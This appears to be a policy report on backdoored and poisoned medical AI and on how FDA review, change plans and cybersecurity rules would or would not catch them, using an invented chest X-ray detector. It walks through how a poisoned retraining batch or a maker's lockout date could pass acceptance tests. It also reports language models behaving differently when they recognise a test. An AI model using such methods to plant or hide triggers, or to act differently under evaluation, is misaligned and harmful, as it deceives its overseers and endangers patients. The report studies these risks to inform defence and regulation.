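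Other methods look for triggers while the model is in use. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a defense for general models that answer questions about images. It flags inputs that cause an unusual shift of attention between the image and the text. In tests with half or a tenth of the training data poisoned, it caught every triggered input for three types of trigger, with false alarms on 1% to 5% of clean inputs. The defense needs access to the model's attention at run time, but no knowledge of the trigger.

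When a trigger is rare, even a false alarm rate of 1% to 5% produces far more false alarms than real detections. Among the invented detector's 20,000 daily scans, the defense would raise between 200 and 1,000 false alarms for about one scan with the corner mark. That may be acceptable if the defense corrects the flagged answers automatically and without harm, but not if a person has to look at each alarm.

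Heat maps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer, are an easier check. Nwadike and colleagues found that the color lay over the lungs on clean X-rays but moved toward the patch on patched ones. A radiologist who sees an empty corner highlighted has good reason to distrust the model. The team did not test a patch in a place where disease might appear. Heat maps would also not help much against a trigger that suppresses alerts, because a radiologist has little reason to open the heat map for a scan without an alert.

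The content of written answers can be checked directly. The *Nature Medicine* team compared its models' statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in near-real time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were right, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one flag in five was wrong.

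This method needs only the model's output, and it applies whether a false statement came from an attacker or an ordinary error. But it can't remove the cause, and it can check only claims that the database covers. Nothing similar exists for the collapsed-lung detector, since no database lists in advance which patients have a collapsed lung.

### Models that recognize a test

Even without an attacker, a large language model may learn in training to behave differently under test. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that some of their models wrote, in their reasoning before answering, that they were probably being tested. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognizing a test. In reports from 2026, developers still treat this as a limit on what they can conclude from safety evaluations.

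Medical benchmarks should be easy for such a model to recognize. Exam questions describe tidy cases, include the relevant facts and offer a few possible answers, while real patient records may contain copied paragraphs, abbreviations, contradictions and pages of irrelevant detail. A high score is therefore evidence of how the model behaves on exams, and the regulator has to assume that it behaves the same way with real patients.

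The assumption that a model performs the same in use as in testing may well hold for most medical questions. The developers' findings mainly concern honesty and safety, and a model gains nothing obvious by giving worse diagnoses outside a test. But if the FDA cleared a language model largely on its benchmark scores, it couldn't use those scores to check the assumption. Testing on unedited hospital records, in exactly the format the product will receive, would make the test harder for the model to recognize. Comparing those answers with its answers to polished versions of the same cases would show whether the format matters. Reading the model's reasoning for remarks about tests isn't enough, because a model can react to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

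### How realistic the attacks are

The attacker's access varies a good deal across these experiments. Skeptics object that it is more than anyone would have in practice.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Amount altered |
|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues | Training images and labels | 40% of images |
| Tamang | Training images and labels | 1% to 10% of images |
| Lyu and colleagues | Training notes, labels and the training procedure | A portion of the notes |
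| *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* | Web text that developers may collect | 0.001% of tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | Some training documents | About 250 documents |
| Clarke and colleagues | Some fine-tuning examples | From about 500 examples |

The objection is convincing against the 2021 experiment if the attacker is an outsider. It also holds for *BadCLM*, where the attacker changes the training procedure, but a contractor, a dishonest employee or the supplier of a borrowed model could have the access to do this. The misinformation attack requires almost no access, because attackers need only "host harmful information online", according to the researchers quoted by Futurism. An attacker can't be sure, though, that a developer will collect it.

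In the experiments on models that answer questions about images, a backdoor failed completely when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. This need not contradict Souly and colleagues. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion, 0.1% of a modest data set may have been too few.

A backdoor attack also requires someone to present the trigger to the model after the backdoor is planted. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers on attacks and defenses in healthcare AI and assessed what different attackers could realistically do. Doctors and nurses can choose a model's inputs and see its outputs, but they usually have no influence on its training. Companies that supply models may control both the data and the model. Insurers may have the strongest financial motive but have very little access. Criminals normally lack direct access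 too, but they can exploit known weaknesses in hospital image archives and outdated operating systems, and might poison training data that way. A criminal group might therefore need help from a supplier and from someone inside a hospital.

Healthcare fraud offers a motive for such cooperation. Chang and colleagues cite a US prosecution of 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The defendants evidently did not use backdoored AI, which suggests that fraudsters have easier methods.

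Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that an attacker could realistically get the access needed to poison a medical model. Their article, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*), draws on 41 security studies and argues that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a model, whatever the size of the training set. A radiology technician or a data analyst could add that many during ordinary work. In one of the article's eight scenarios, an insider slips 250 to 300 altered images into a training set of a million, and a pneumonia detector begins to miss the disease in certain groups of patients. In another, someone at a foundation model supplier poisons the model, and between 50 and 200 institutions inherit the backdoor.

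Abtahi and colleagues describe their attack scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. They rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. The estimate that detection would typically take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years, is expert judgment. Much of the evidence on images comes from standard datasets of everyday photographs. An insider who alters 250 images in a million changes 0.025% of the data, a fortieth of the lowest rate Tamang tried. Tamang's results therefore can't show whether the attack would work at that rate on X-rays, or whether the search would find it.

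In the pneumonia scenario, no one has to deliver the trigger, because the model reacts to signs of age, sex or ancestry already in the patient's image. But that also makes the behavior easier to find. If a tenth of all patients have the trigger, about a tenth of the test scans will too, and a tester who calculates sensitivity separately for each group will see the gap. Abtahi and colleagues argue that investigators may mistake such a gap for a known disparity in healthcare and look no further. That is plausible, though a regulator could demand a correction without knowing whether the gap was deliberate.

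Abtahi and colleagues propose defending against backdoors by running models from several suppliers on the same cases and investigating any pattern in their disagreements. A second detector without the backdoor would flag the collapsed lung that the first one missed. This requires no access to weights or training data, but hospitals would have to pay for several products, and nobody has yet tested it against poisoning in clinical use. It would also fail if all the suppliers had built their models on the same poisoned foundation model.

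*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes the risk of hidden instructions in a web page or clinical note that a language model reads while it works. According to the article, this risk is often more pressing than poisoned training data for systems that look up documents or carry out tasks. An attacker who can write in a patient's record doesn't need access to the training data.

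The objection about access doesn't apply when the maker plants the trigger, and makers can have a legitimate reason to do so. In *StealthMark*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a hidden trigger that lets a company prove a rival has copied its model, and tested it on models that outline organs or growths in medical images. The trigger leaves the outline unchanged but slightly alters the probabilities behind it. A program that analyzes those probabilities then produces a QR code identifying the owner. With one widely used model, it worked more than 95% of the time and reduced ordinary performance by less than 1%.

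This backdoor is meant to be harmless, but a test of only the final outlines could not detect it. Yu and colleagues also warn that real medical images often contain dark borders, patches of color and overlaid text that resemble the triggers in earlier ownership schemes. With such a scheme, a patient's scan could accidentally trigger the mark that the maker added to protect its property.

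## The text of the rules: what premarket review and pre-approved change plans examine

To search a model for a backdoor, an examiner needs its weights, its training data or at least a working copy to experiment on. The FDA does not normally ask for any of them. Its reviewers work mainly from the maker's written description of the device and the maker's own test results.

### What a maker submits

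The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance on what a submission for an AI-enabled device should contain. According to *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the draft covers risk assessment, data management, the model and its development, validation, the user interface and labeling, and a public summary. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) reports that the draft also covers bias, human factors (how people use the device in practice) and cybersecurity, including a list of threats to AI models.

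For the invented collapsed-lung detector, the submission would describe where the training scans came from, who labeled them and how many collapsed lungs the model found in a separate set of test scans. It would also include the instructions for radiologists. All of this could be accurate and complete without mentioning the corner mark, because an honest maker doesn't know about it.

The agency published the draft on January 7, 2025, and still has not finalized it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing it is one of the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. Even final guidance contains only recommendations, except where it cites a law or regulation. Drafts still have some force in practice. The consultancy Innolitics tells companies that reviewers may ask for information that clearly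 comes from a draft, and that providing it is usually better than arguing.

### Who tests the model

On an older, undated web page, the FDA says that for products including complex medical devices, it reviews the results of companies' tests and "does not develop or test products itself". Newer documents follow the same approach. In its 2024 guidance on change plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the FDA asks for a description of the model and of how the maker collects, labels and stores its data, but not for the weights or the scans, although reviewers can request more information.

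Some FDA scientists have tested devices' AI models as well as reading reports. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a former employee as saying that these scientists tried to "break" the models by testing them in a variety of clinical situations and checking whether performance got worse over time.

Both accounts can be true if the agency usually bases its decisions on companies' own results and its scientists also examine some models themselves. Reuters did not report how many models the scientists examined or whether they had the weights. Such tests are more likely to expose a dormant fault than to expose an arbitrary mark that an attacker chose as a trigger.

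Most of these scientists worked in the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability, which had grown to about 40 people by early 2025. About 15 of them then left or lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign, according to FDA insiders who spoke to Reuters. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI-enabled devices, lost about a third of its staff of around 30. Two former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled.

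A health department spokesperson told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting specialists. The standards may be the same, but the number of staff limits how many experiments the agency can do. The FDA authorized 335 AI-enabled devices in 2025, which would have been more than eight per scientist for the full division and more than 13 for each of the 25 who remained. This is a serious loss for detecting hidden behavior, because hands-on experiments are the only part of premarket review that can go beyond the test cases the maker chose.

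The comparison with an older device at the core of a 510(k) review doesn't make up for this. Kim points out that a model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, reveals almost nothing about what the trained model does. A clean detector and a backdoored one could have the same architecture, intended use and test scores. Kim also objects that the FDA assigns risk classes largely by purpose, so an image analyzer that uses deep learning to outline parts of the body gets the same class as one that only lets the user adjust brightness and contrast. This objection is weaker for the detector, because the triage software category has its own testing requirements.

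### How often makers report clinical studies

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public information on all 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. That information included a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and a statement that there had been no such study for 218 (24%). It did not specify whether there had been one for the remaining 180.

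Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomized. Another 41 followed patients forward in time without randomization, 193 used existing records, and the rest did not report a design. More randomized studies would do little to reveal a rare trigger, because they also enroll ordinary patients.

Subgroup results can reveal a trigger such as a patient's age or sex, but only 117 of the 505 studies (23%) gave information on age groups, and 145 (29%) gave it by sex. The FDA may have seen subgroup results that the public documents omit.

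Windecker and colleagues also found that only 30% of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. But two-thirds of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with a quarter of the rest, and hardware can fail in ways unrelated to diagnostic accuracy, so the difference doesn't show that clinical studies prevent recalls.

### How a change plan works

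A maker normally needs to file a new submission if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI developers, who like to retrain their models as they collect more data. In 2019 the FDA proposed approving such changes in advance, and in December 2022 Congress enacted the idea as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a maker needs no new 510(k) or supplementary application for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorized.

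The law covers all types of devices, and the December 2024 guidance applies it to AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August, is the current version and keeps the same basic structure. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials stressed that change plans are optional.

A plan has three parts. For the invented detector, they might look like this:

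| Part | What it contains | The detector's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it must reach | Retrain once a year on new chest X-rays to find more collapsed lungs |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing updates | Test each new version on separate scans and release it only if sensitivity is above 85% and false alarms have not increased |
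| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and ways to reduce the risks | More collapsed lungs found, but a risk of worse results for some groups of patients |

The FDA recommends that a pre-approved change plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from additional scanner models, and adapting the device to a subgroup of its existing patients. The device must keep its intended use. These plans are poorly suited to updates that a foundation model's supplier makes on its own schedule, because the device maker can't specify them in advance.

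One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The maker may retrain it under the plan to reduce false alarms. In one scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, which nobody had planned. The maker then needs a new submission to add this ability to the device's official uses. So the FDA anticipates that retraining can produce unplanned behavior, but the maker in this example files the submission only because it noticed the behavior and wanted to advertise it.

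Updates may be automatic, with software retraining and replacing the model without a person's involvement. The FDA says that plans for such updates are more complex but that it will consider them, and it suggests that makers limit how far an automatic update can go. It also wants makers to discuss these updates with the agency before applying. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that relying on individual discussions could lead to inconsistent advice.

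A plan must also state whether every hospital gets the same update or each device adapts to local data. If the detector adapts locally, an attacker who poisons it at one hospital can affect only that hospital's version. But that version would rarely encounter the corner mark by accident, and nobody could detect a pattern by pooling its results with those from hospitals that use different versions.

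It is hard to say how many devices have a change plan. The 2024 guidance gives no number, but someone could count these devices using the FDA's authorization letters, which are supposed to identify each plan by title and version.

### One poisoned batch, step by step

Suppose one outside clinic supplies 10,000 scans for the detector's yearly retraining. Someone with access to the clinic's image archive has taken 300 scans that show a collapsed lung, added the corner mark and changed their labels to "healthy". Suppose also that this plants a backdoor in the detector. It is uncertain whether 300 images would be enough, but experiments on language models suggest that they might be.

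The maker has its best chance of catching the attack while collecting the data. In its guidance, the FDA asks how the maker will choose sites and cases, establish the correct diagnosis, check data quality and trace problems to their source. It also asks what controls would prevent the "malicious addition or deletion of data", but this is one of many example questions, and the FDA notes that not all of them apply to every submission.

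Ordinary security controls would protect the files only after they reach the maker. An access log would show if an employee later changed a label, but these labels were already false when the batch arrived. Rereading the scans would work much better. If radiologists checked a random 500 of the 10,000, they would find about 15 collapsed lungs labeled "healthy". If the same 300 scans were part of a batch of 100,000, a check of 500 would find only one or two on average, and would find none 22% of the time.

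The maker's response to the wrong labels is just as important. If it corrects only those 15, 285 wrong labels remain. If it rereads the entire batch and corrects every label, the mark no longer predicts a healthy lung and the attack fails, even if nobody notices the mark. But the guidance does not require a maker to reread labels it gets from outside. It calls for a description of how the maker establishes the correct diagnosis and whether any of that process is automatic. A maker that copied the labels from the clinic's records could provide this truthfully and still train on all 300 false labels.

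The plan must state what prompts retraining, which parts of the model may change and how the maker will limit overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning general patterns. Unlike a failed training run, which would be obvious, the poisoned run looks normal because the marked scans all follow the same simple rule, which the model learns easily. At this point the maker has both the weights and the complete training data, so it could run the kind of clustering search Tamang tested on X-rays. The guidance's questions about retraining don't cover this type of search.

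In the acceptance test that comes next, the new version finds 273 of the 300 collapsed lungs, or 91%, compared with 90% for the original version. Allowing for chance, its true sensitivity could be as low as 87.8%, which is still above the plan's limit of 85%. False alarms also haven't increased, so the new version passes.

Under the guidance, makers should keep test scans separate from training scans and generally take them from different sites, because a model tested on data like its training data can look better than it is. But this separation also keeps the poisoned clinic's marked scans out of the test. Including them would help reveal the backdoor only if the maker corrected their labels first. With the false labels, the test would count the detector as correct each time it failed to flag a marked scan.

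A failed test does not always block a release. The FDA wants the plan to state that the maker will not release a change after an "unresolvable" failure. Baumhardt explains in *Small Change* (2025) that a maker may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when, for example, someone loaded the wrong files, but it also means that the maker's own diagnosis of a suspicious result can determine whether the investigation continues.

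Another question in the guidance is whether the maker will run the updated model on data from earlier patients, if such data are available. The question is meant to keep patients and users informed, but it could lead to a much stronger test. The older version of the detector has no backdoor, so a disagreement between the two versions is a clue. Suppose the maker could obtain a year's scans from all 500 hospitals, or 7.3 million, and that radiologists confirmed a collapsed lung in 2% of them, or 146,000. About seven of those 146,000 scans would have the corner mark by accident. The old version would have flagged six or seven of them, and the new one would flag none.

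The two versions might also disagree on 3,000 other collapsed lungs for ordinary reasons. The probability of a marked scan appearing among those 3,000 by chance is only about 15%, so six or seven would stand out if someone compared the corners of the images. The maker would need an enormous number of hospital scans and would have to look for visual features that the disagreements share. Even then, the method would miss a trigger that never occurs by accident.

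When the maker releases the new version, it should tell users what has changed and update the labeling and version information. It should also have a plan to monitor the device and, where applicable, return to an earlier version. Hospitals would learn that sensitivity had risen from 90% to 91%, which is true for ordinary patients. The FDA would not review the new version. Section 515C allows the agency to require notification if a device does not function as intended under its plan, but the maker can report only the problems it has detected.

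Finally, the maker records the change in its quality system. The plan is supposed to ensure that the maker produces and keeps the same information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. These records would show that the maker added 10,000 scans from the clinic and retrained the model, and that the model passed the test. They would show nothing wrong, so the update would appear to comply with the plan. If investigators later discovered the poisoning, the FDA might treat it as a failure of data management, which the guidance gives as an example of a deviation from the plan.

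The backdoor could also survive the next review. When submitting the detector later for a different change, the maker should summarize the updates made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. Under Section 515C, a competitor that uses the detector as the point of comparison for its own 510(k) must use the version from before the changes. Once the FDA clears a later submission that includes the updates, competitors can use the updated, poisoned version too.

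### When the maker is the source

If the company itself wants a hidden function, that same company writes the plan, chooses the test scans, runs the tests, decides whether the results meet the plan's criteria and keeps the records. The FDA approves the methods in advance but does not ordinarily see the results.

The original submission could even be honest, because the company could add the function in an update after FDA review. For example, it could put a lockout date in the code of the third version and run the acceptance test before that date, so the test would pass without any falsified results.

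An update that departs from the authorized change plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded". The FDA can seize such products or ask a court to stop their sale, but it must first discover the departure. An inspector who visits the company can compare its quality records with the plan, which may expose a missing test or an unexplained change. If the records describe the update as routine retraining, the inspector would have little reason to read the code.

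A company's history of breaking quality rules can also affect whether it gets a plan. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must reject the plan if the company's manufacturing does not meet the rules. For a 510(k), the FDA can withhold clearance over violations only if they are substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. Nearly all AI-enabled devices fall under this weaker 510(k) rule.

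The plan offers more protection against a single dishonest employee. If different people control the training data and the test data, the employee can't easily adjust both. Quality rules also require the company to review and approve design changes, so someone else may ask why a date appears in the code. The guidance's question about malicious changes is less helpful, because it concerns "unauthorized access" and the employee may have permission to edit the data. Ropes & Gray notes that the guidance does not explain how design control rules apply to changes under a plan. Companies therefore have to work out much of this protection themselves.

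### What a plan gives investigators

Kim criticizes the FDA for moving from preventing harm before sale to correcting it afterwards, and change plans fit that description. But skipping one premarket review may do little to reduce the chance of catching a hidden trigger. Without a plan, the maker of the detector would have submitted the retrained version for a new 510(k), and the FDA's reviewers would have read that it found 273 of 300 collapsed lungs. That result would have given them no cause for concern, though they might have asked how the new clinic labeled its scans, and that question could have exposed the attack.

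A plan also creates evidence that might not otherwise exist. The maker is supposed to compare each update with both the original device and the last modified version, so it has to keep working copies of them. The copy of the original is useful if the maker retrains every year and leaves the poisoned scans in its data. The next version would then have the same backdoor as the last one, so comparing those two would not reveal it, but comparing the new version with the clean original could.

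Suppose a radiologist eventually suspects the corner mark. An investigator can add it to ten scans that every version flagged correctly and run them again. If the first two versions still raise an alert and the third does not, the backdoor must have entered with the third. The investigator could then use the data records to identify the clinic whose scans the maker had added for that version, and quickly search 10,000 scans for the mark. Meanwhile, the maker could return every hospital to the second version.

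This works only if the company has kept the data as well as the models. The guidance asks makers how they will store data and whether they will remove data that are obsolete or no longer needed. A company that deletes old training scans might destroy the evidence before anyone suspects a problem. The quality rules that the guidance cites required companies to keep records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after release. In February 2026, a new regulation based on an international standard replaced most of those rules with requirements that the FDA considers substantially similar.

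If the first version of the device already has the backdoor and the maker built it on another company's foundation model, the maker's records may show only which model it used. The investigator would then need the supplier's training data, but the device's change plan does not require the supplier to keep that data.

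## The text of the rules: what the cybersecurity requirements examine

Cybersecurity rules exist because someone may want a device to fail, so they are the part of US device law most likely to require a search for backdoors. To test this, suppose the hypothetical collapsed-lung detector has two backdoors. One is a line of code that stops all alerts after a certain date. The other is in the weights of the model, which has learned to treat the corner mark as a sign of health.

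### Which devices the law covers

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA used to handle cybersecurity through its general quality rules and guidance. In December 2022 Congress added a cybersecurity provision, section 524B, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The provision, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to "cyber devices". A cyber device contains software that the maker has validated, installed or authorized, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

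The FDA interprets the second condition broadly. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its current guidance on premarket submissions, treats a device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if only a service technician uses the port. The detector receives its scans over hospital networks, so it meets the condition.

The maker of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them in coordination with the people who report them;
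- design and maintain the device through processes that give "reasonable assurance" that it and related systems are secure;
- release patches on a regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the software components in the product.

The FDA's guidance defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit, and a trigger in the weights seems to fit that definition. So if a researcher discovered the corner mark, the maker would have a procedure for receiving the report and probably a legal duty to fix the detector quickly, but that duty covers only vulnerabilities that somebody has found.

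Section 524B took effect on March 29, 2023, and applies to companies that file a submission, so the maker of a device cleared earlier has no duties under it until it files again for that device. Lin and colleagues counted 691 AI-enabled devices cleared by July 2023, and makers must have submitted most of those before the law took effect. The FDA's list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, so roughly four in ten may have entered the market without a review under section 524B. Makers have since submitted newer versions of some of these devices. The law also leaves intact the FDA's general authority over the safety of older devices.

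When an older device does return to the FDA, the review may be light. The FDA recommends less documentation for changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a changed algorithm with the same architecture, software structure and connectivity. The guidance doesn't specify whether retrained weights count as such a change, but retraining usually alters none of the three. If they do count, the maker would submit an SBOM, any changes to its vulnerability plan, and a statement about critical vulnerabilities and recent fixes. Retraining that introduced the corner-mark backdoor could therefore pass as a change unlikely to affect cybersecurity, unless the FDA already had a specific concern about the device.

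### Thinking like an attacker

Section 524B is binding, but most of the detail is in nonbinding FDA guidance. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to check their practices against the guidance anyway.

The guidance recommends that every submission include a threat model, an analysis of how someone could attack each part of the system and what would stop them. It also recommends that makers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter the messages on it, and that they consider risks from suppliers, manufacturing and updates. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, but a thorough threat model for the detector would include a clinic that sends poisoned scans and a supplier whose foundation model already has a backdoor. Listing these threats does not by itself detect a backdoor, but it gives an FDA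 reviewer a reason to ask what the maker did about them.

The guidance also separates security risks from ordinary safety risks, which could change how a maker treats a dormant fault. Suppose the maker learns that the corner mark suppresses alerts and believes this is an innocent bug. In an ordinary risk assessment, the maker might accept the bug because the mark rarely appears by accident and a radiologist still reads every scan. In a security assessment, the maker has to consider how easily someone could exploit the bug, and anyone who can edit an image could add the mark at will. The FDA describes much the same situation, in which users encounter a fault only sporadically but an attacker triggers it continuously.

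### What the security tests would find

Makers should also submit the results of security tests. The guidance suggests several kinds, which differ greatly in how well they would detect the two backdoors.

**Code analysis** has the best chance of finding the date condition. Static analysis examines the program without running it, and a reviewer who reads the code around the alert function would see a date comparison that the function doesn't need. Dynamic analysis examines the program while it runs. Some tools record which lines a set of tests has executed, and the line that stops the alerts would appear as never run. The same methods can expose other planted functions, such as the hard-coded network address in Contec's patient monitors.

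No comparable method works on the weights, because nearly all of them are used in the calculation for every scan. A code analyzer would examine the program that loads and multiplies the weights, and that program is the same whether or not the model has a backdoor.

The FDA's guidance says device makers don't have to submit source code, but recommends they keep control of it throughout the device's life, for example by depositing a copy with an independent third party. Such a copy would be very useful to investigators after an incident, though some suppliers don't let device makers see their code.

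**Fuzz testing** feeds a program large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs and checks for crashes and other errors. The tester might send the detector a truncated image, a negative image width or a patient name of a million characters. An X-ray with a small mark in the corner is a valid image, and "no alert" is a valid answer, so even a fuzzer that happened to produce the right mark would record a normal result. A fuzzer that varies only the images would also miss the date condition. A tester who also varied the system clock might trigger it, but would notice only by checking that the detector still flags known collapsed lungs.

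In **penetration testing**, specialists try to break into the system. They might discover that they can log in to the update server with a default password and replace the detector's model file with their own. That is useful to know because the real attacker could have used the same route. But testers can do this job perfectly without checking whether the model was already compromised. Under the guidance, makers should state the scope of the test, so a reviewer can at least see whether it included the computers used for training.

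Testers who work for the maker may be reluctant to report a function that their employer wanted. The guidance partly addresses this by calling for a description of how independent the testers were from the developers. It also calls for the original report when an outside company did the testing, which makes it harder for the maker to leave out an unfavorable finding. However, the maker still chooses the company and sets the scope of the testing.

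### Software lists and signatures

An SBOM is useful because security agencies and researchers publish vulnerabilities by component and version. If someone finds a flaw in an image-processing library, every maker and hospital with an SBOM can check which products contain that library. The maker should also state whether each component's supplier still maintains it and when support will end, and identify all known vulnerabilities.

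The detector's date condition would not appear in any public list of vulnerabilities. Its model might appear in the SBOM as a file with a name, a version and a supplier, but that entry would not show what the model had learned or from which scans. SBOM entries would become useful if somebody discovered a backdoor in a widely used foundation model, because hospitals could then find every device that contains it. That would work only if makers listed their models, including the ones they adapted from someone else's. The guidance discusses software components but doesn't specify whether they include trained weights.

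Digital signatures guard against tampering after the maker has finished a file. A hash function reduces the file to a short string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The maker signs this string with a secret key. The detector then computes the hash again and uses a matching public key to check the signature. The guidance recommends that devices reject any update that fails the check and verify their software again before running it.

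If an attacker replaced the model on its way to a hospital, the signature check would fail and the detector would reject the file, provided that the signature covered the weights as well as the program. The check would not protect against the poisoned training batch, because the maker itself would sign the backdoored model. In its advice on incoming data, the FDA says more generally that cryptographic checks "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity".

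Signatures can still help an investigator. If 500 hospitals have files with the same hash, they have the same model, and a test on one copy applies to all of them. The guidance advises makers to block downgrades to older software unless safety requires one, because attackers sometimes reinstall old versions to exploit flaws that a later update fixed. This block could also stop a maker from restoring a clean earlier model, so before the need arises, the maker should build a way to authorize that return, such as signing a special downgrade request.

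In a passage that comes close to naming hidden conditional behavior, the guidance says makers should describe any "functionality that is built in but not currently used or enabled", including dormant application functions, and provide assurance that nobody can activate or misuse it. This would reveal a disabled service mode or an unfinished feature, but not a backdoor that the maker didn't know about or chose to hide. The omission could still matter later, because a false description is easier to prove in court than an intention to deceive.

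### AI threats in the 2025 draft

The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025 is more specific. In it, the FDA lists seven AI risks that an attacker could create or make worse:

| Risk in the draft | What the attacker does | Could it create a hidden trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds false or altered data | Yes |
| Model bias | Skews training data, plants backdoors or exploits a biased pretrained model | Yes |
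| Overfitting | Makes the model fit its training data too closely, so it copes badly with altered patient data | Possibly |
| Model evasion | Alters an input to fool the model | No, it exploits an existing weakness |
| Performance drift | Shifts the data over time so that the model gets worse | Not usually |
| Model inversion or stealing | Copies the model or infers details about it | No |
| Data leakage | Gains access to sensitive data | No |

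The draft mentions backdoors only under model bias, as a way to "later trigger biased behaviors". The corner mark fits poorly under that heading because it would suppress alerts for patients of every age, sex and ancestry. A maker that took the heading literally might only compare results between groups of patients.

For data poisoning, the draft suggests validating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, and checking integrity with hashes. Hashes would confirm that the batch from the outside clinic arrived exactly as the clinic sent it, including the 300 mislabeled scans. Validation would catch the attack if radiologists reread the scans, but much less reliably if it only checked that every file had a label. Looking for anomalies could include a clustering search like the one Tamang tested, though the draft doesn't name a method.

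The draft also suggests adversarial training, in which developers alter training images to fool the model and then train it to answer correctly. This mainly protects against small changes to an image. It might weaken the backdoor if some of the altered images had marks like the one in the corner and were correctly labeled, but the developers would have to include such marks without knowing which one mattered.

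Another suggestion is differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of each example, usually by capping its effect on the weights and adding random noise. The strength of the protection depends on a number, ε, that the developer chooses. If an attacker alters k scans, then in the simplest version of the method:

chance of any result with the altered scans ≤ e^(k × ε) × chance of that result without them

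With ε = 1 and a single altered scan, the attacker can make a backdoored model at most 2.7 times as likely. With 300 altered scans the factor is e^300, a number with 131 digits, which makes the guarantee useless. Lowering ε to 0.01 would reduce the factor to about 20, but the noise would probably ruin the detector. The FDA warns that the method can reduce accuracy. The added noise may still make some attacks less effective in practice, but the guarantee is very weak against an attack of this size.

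Two of the other suggestions could be counterproductive. Secure multi-party computation lets several hospitals train a model together without showing each other their data, but it could also prevent the maker from rereading the clinic's scans. Watermarking a model to prove ownership can involve a hidden trigger, as in *StealthMark*, so a maker following this advice could add undisclosed conditional behavior to its own product.

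The draft calls for at least fuzz tests, penetration tests, and an explanation of why the testing suits the model's risks, but it does not call for a search for triggers in the finished weights.

None of this is binding, but reviewers appear to be acting on it. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security, including ones about data poisoning and control of data. Even companies whose products never go online have received detailed questions. The law firm gives no figures and sells advice on such submissions, but it sees the agency's letters to its clients.

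### Industry documents

A report from AAMI, a US standards organization for medical technology, gives device makers more help with their threat models. According to Hogan Lovells, AAMI CR515:2025 describes 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning, including poisoning of data or weights to introduce backdoors, tampering with a model's outputs, and attacks through compromised machine-learning libraries. The FDA has recognized the report, so makers can cite it in their submissions, but they don't have to use it.

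The Health Sector Coordinating Council's cybersecurity group, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organizations, also issued voluntary guidance in November 2025. Tamang writes that the guidance identifies model poisoning as a threat that calls for secure design and incident response plans. An executive order from June 2026 directs federal agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools. Tamang points out that the order doesn't mention data poisoning.

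### Europe puts poisoning into law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to model poisoning, which targets pretrained components. The article doesn't prescribe a test, and because of the words "where appropriate", a maker could argue that a measure isn't needed. But a maker that had done nothing about poisoning would have to justify that under a binding law.

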